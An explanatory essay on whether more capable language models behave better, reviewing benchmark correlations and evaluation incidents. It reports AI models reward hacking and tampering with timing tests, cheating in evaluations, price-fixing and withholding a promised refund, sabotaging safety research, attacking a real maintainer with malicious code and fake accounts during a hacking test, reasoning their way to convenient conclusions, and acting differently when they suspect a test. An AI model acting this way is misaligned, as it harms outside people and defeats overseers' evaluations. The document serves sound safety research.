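Language models' scores on tests of ethical knowledge and tests of conduct relate very differently to their general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found this in *Safetywashing*, which measured how closely the results of common safety tests followed general capability across dozens of models. They were mainly worried that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Their comparison is also relevant to the common expectation that more intelligent machines behave better, which implies that models that score higher for capability should also score higher for conduct.

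### More knowledge, worse conduct

The main analysis covered 26 chat models, from a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters to the much larger Mixtral 8x22B. It had four steps:

1. The researchers collected each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, including school maths, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. They rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and the same spread.
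3. They found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation between the models, and they used it as each model's capability score.
4. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse order.

They arranged every safety test so that a higher score meant better behaviour. Three of the tests concerned ethics:

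| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computation used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

For comparison, American students' maths scores on two admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of 81.5%. ETHICS scores were therefore about as closely related to general ability as scores on one maths exam are to scores on another. On the two tests of conduct, more capable models tended to do worse.

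Scores in the MACHIAVELLI games changed little from model to model, so the correlation mostly reflects the order of small differences and is less alarming than it looks. For sycophancy, the pattern was almost as strong in base models (−65.6%), so training on people's ratings can't fully explain it. Very small models may often fail to identify which answer the user wants. They would then score well for conduct without having any more integrity than large models that identify the answer and give it.

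Ren and colleagues warn against relying on a general distinction between tests of knowledge and tests of propensity (what a model tends to do) without measuring each test. Three tests are too few to establish a rule, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, published more recent evidence in July 2026. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports how often models break the rules in tests of hacking skills. Every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, for example by looking up solutions online or attacking a computer that was not the target. But the more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than the others, and AISI concluded that the details of training have a large influence.

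In April 2026, UK AISI tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to continue it. Models that one company develops within a short time can evidently behave very differently.

### Cheating, and saying that it was wrong

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 repeatedly found ways to get a high score on programming tasks without doing the work. In one task, it was meant to make a program run faster but instead tampered with how the test measured time. To see whether the model had misunderstood the rules, METR asked it whether this behaviour fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no ten times out of ten.

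The newer models that AISI tested were less forthcoming. They did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said that what they had done was allowed, and AISI thinks this may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. But misunderstanding can't explain the runs in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

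Simulated businesses test conduct in work closer to the dialysis company's. In Andon Labs's Vending-Bench, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and tries to make as much money as it can. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000, then a record. It also agreed on prices with competitors and promised a customer a refund that it decided not to send. In a different business test, according to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

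These models were good at the work, and at least Fable 5 could state the norm it broke. However, a model may treat a simulated business as a game, much as an honest person bluffs at poker. It may also take an instruction to maximise profit to mean that any tactic is allowed. Researchers need a case involving real people to know whether a model would do the same to them.

### A real target

Such a case occurred by accident in July 2026, when AISI was testing how well models could hack into a simulated network to retrieve hidden data. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious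 code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe this, the incident would be poor evidence about its values, since attacking a fictional person harms nobody. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the run in a simulation.

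The researchers started from a point just before the attack. A model on a long task works partly from summaries of its own progress, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. For each edited summary, they let Mythos 5 continue the task while another program imitated the internet, and they separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

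With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The direct prohibition stopped most of the attacks, while extensive evidence that a real person would suffer had stopped none. Similarly, the model that traded on inside information did so almost whenever its instructions encouraged it. Both models' conduct depended much more on their instructions than on who would be hurt.

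Other models had this problem too. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But the result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between words and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Did the models know while they were acting?

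A correct answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the model was thinking of that answer when it acted, because the question draws attention to the person who might be harmed. Similarly, a busy nurse can forget that a patient is afraid of needles but remember at once when a colleague asks. In the runs where a model attacked, its written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. In many runs, the models seem to have overlooked the harm rather than considered it and decided that it didn't matter.

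A reminder may help a model that forgets to think about harm, but not one that thinks about it and carries on. This difference matters for correcting the behaviour, but it matters little to the maintainer. A system motivated by concern for other people would presumably check whether they were real before attacking them, so failing to check is also a sign of weak value motivation.

When models did think about the question, they often reasoned badly. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 saw that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence of that. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable models from the same company, so a lack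 of ability is not a good explanation for the bad reasoning. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. Anthropic reached a similar view in September 2026, after studying four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library from which programmers install code, while repeatedly saying it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the task, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but tended not to when doing so would have interfered with the task.

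This is messier than the case of the amoralist, who sees clearly what is right and doesn't care. Mythos 5's drive to finish the task seems to have distorted its view of the facts, so that no conflict with its stated values appeared. A dialysis system with a strong drive to make sales might likewise conclude, on thin evidence, that patients enjoy their clinic visits, and still give excellent answers in a test of what patients value.

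Another of the four incidents was different. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise because the company shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic replayed the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often, which is what one would expect if the main problem was a misunderstanding. By contrast, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, and AISI's 16 edits did not make it stop.

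Such replays provide limited evidence. A model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced it, and its answers to later questions may be inaccurate. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm to Anthropic when told that no outside observer would see its answer. All the evidence also comes from hacking exercises, in which the model's task is to attack something. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

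### Do newer models behave better?

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks were. In each one, the model started from a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise and could try to get further by attacking someone outside it. The table shows how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
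|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Attacks generally became less common in Anthropic's newer models after Mythos 5, but more common in OpenAI's from GPT-5.5 to Sol and then to Astra. If capability improved conduct, attacks should have become less common at both companies. Astra's behavior is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it said, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated. Its attacks were still outside the scope of the exercise.

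The zeros in the table also have different causes. When Opus 5.5 didn't attack, the reason in its reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. For GPT-5.5, and for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in the runs where they didn't attack, the reasons were mostly practical obstacles. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 with the same priorities might overcome those obstacles and attack more often. A low rate of misconduct is good evidence of restraint only if the model was able to misbehave, and the same problem applies to the sycophancy scores of very small models.

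Even when a model mentions harm as it holds back, its restraint can be misleading, because it may behave well when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't tell whether the newer models have better values or are better at recognising tests.

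Anthropic has some evidence that better training is part of the explanation. On a test that its researchers kept out of training, biased reasoning generally declined from one released model to the next. Adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced it further. The researchers did not find a single cause of Mythos 5's bias. Some transcripts from its reinforcement learning contained biased reasoning, but such reasoning did not become more common during training, so Anthropic doubts that the training tasks rewarded it directly. AISI suspects that training favoured finishing tasks, but says its evidence is indirect because it lacks details of how Anthropic trained the model.

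The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's exercises, the corresponding rates for the two newer models were 1% and 0.3%. In Anthropic's test, the newer models took harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear what they would have done to a real target.

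Tests before a model's release can also miss the problem. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it described the model's behaviour in tests as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's later exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it had never run a test that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

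### Changing what a system pursues

Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of values, because the models also differ in size, data and training. Researchers can learn more by changing what a single system pursues, or by placing it in surroundings where its behavior shows what it was already pursuing.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave a clear early example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters skilfully, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end.

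The agent was as capable as before, but its behavior in the new levels showed that it had been pursuing something other than what the researchers wanted. The researchers could make this mistake less common by moving the coin in some of the training levels. The experiment shows that skill can carry over to a new situation when the intended goal does not. The experiment isn't relevant to whether understanding brings motivation, because the agent didn't understand what anyone wanted.

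Language models can describe human values, but researchers have changed how models behave with surprisingly little training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives the user code with security holes and doesn't mention them. The examples contained no opinions about people or politics. Afterwards, the model gave malicious or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

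The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it to teach a computer security class. This model did not become hostile. Since the code was the same, the other model's wider behaviour apparently changed because of what the code implied about the assistant. An assistant that secretly gives a user dangerous code is betraying them, while one that supplies it for a class is being helpful.

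The fine-tuned GPT-4o could still hold a conversation and write code, and 6,000 short examples are a tiny amount of training compared with what it had already had. But some of its answers were incoherent, so its abilities may have suffered a little. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with fewer incoherent answers after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned, while more than 99% were coherent. Coherence is a weak test of capability, but the result makes it hard to argue that the models behaved badly because training had broken them.

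The change is also easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred examples of good answers restored normal behaviour. That is too few to teach a model chemistry or make it forget chemistry. The model presumably knew all along which answers people would find acceptable, and training changed whether it gave them.

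*Helpfulness Hurts* found that training a model on coding left most of its compassion for animals in place. This is consistent with capability and values being separable, because practicing a difficult skill neither required the compassion nor removed it.

### Separate settings or connected bundles?

One reading of these experiments is that values and capability vary independently in training, so a developer could set each separately. The other is that models learn values from human writing in connected bundles. If so, changing one value will often change others, and some combinations will be much harder to produce.

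Harmful traits do seem to be linked in these models. Writing insecure code doesn't logically imply a wish to enslave humanity, but people who deceive and endanger others in one way often do so in other ways, at least in stories. A model that has learned to predict human writing will have learned this connection. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that became stronger with the bad training and could control the hostile behaviour. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The training examples had apparently made the model act like a kind of person it had already learned about.

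*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, showed how much such associations matter. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also behaved worse in other situations. In one test, it sabotaged AI safety research code 12% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with instructions that said cheating was acceptable in this case. The model cheated just as much, but without learning that it was the sort of assistant that breaks rules, and the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

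However, this experiment also shows that people can separate bad traits that otherwise occur together. Models with the same habit of cheating behaved badly elsewhere under one set of instructions and mostly normally under another. Mythos 5 may be a further example. It did terrible things in hacking exercises, yet in the four incidents Anthropic studied, it found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they had done. If all bad values came together, a model willing to attack strangers should have been much worse in general. Perhaps the hacking exercises had a similar effect to the instruction that cheating was acceptable, and confined the bad behaviour to tasks of that kind. This is speculative, because nobody has run the experiment on Mythos 5.

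Training that changes one value can change others too, but this doesn't show that values are tied to capability. A model trained to give bad medical advice became hostile in many ways but remained coherent. If capability were tied to values, making a model cruel should also have made it noticeably worse at medicine or mathematics, and making it kinder should have made it better. The experiments show no large effect of this kind, although most measured general ability only roughly. They also started from models that had already learned almost everything they knew, so they can't rule out that a system trained with bad values from the beginning would have learned less, for example because people or other systems refused to cooperate with it.

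So the two readings are compatible. A highly capable model can behave well or badly, and a small amount of training can move it from one to the other. But in either case, human writing makes some combinations of values more natural than others. This partly helps developers. If honesty about side effects goes with honesty about contracts, the dialysis company's supplier doesn't have to train its system on every situation in which it could mislead a patient. However, one badly designed reward, such as one for making sales by any means, could damage the system's conduct in seemingly unrelated parts of its work.

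The bundles may also become weaker. They come from human text, and developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. If AISI is right that this training contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, more of it could strengthen a model's drive to complete tasks relative to the values it learned from people. Anthropic's results suggest that exercises in good behaviour can counteract this if developers keep adding them as the models improve.
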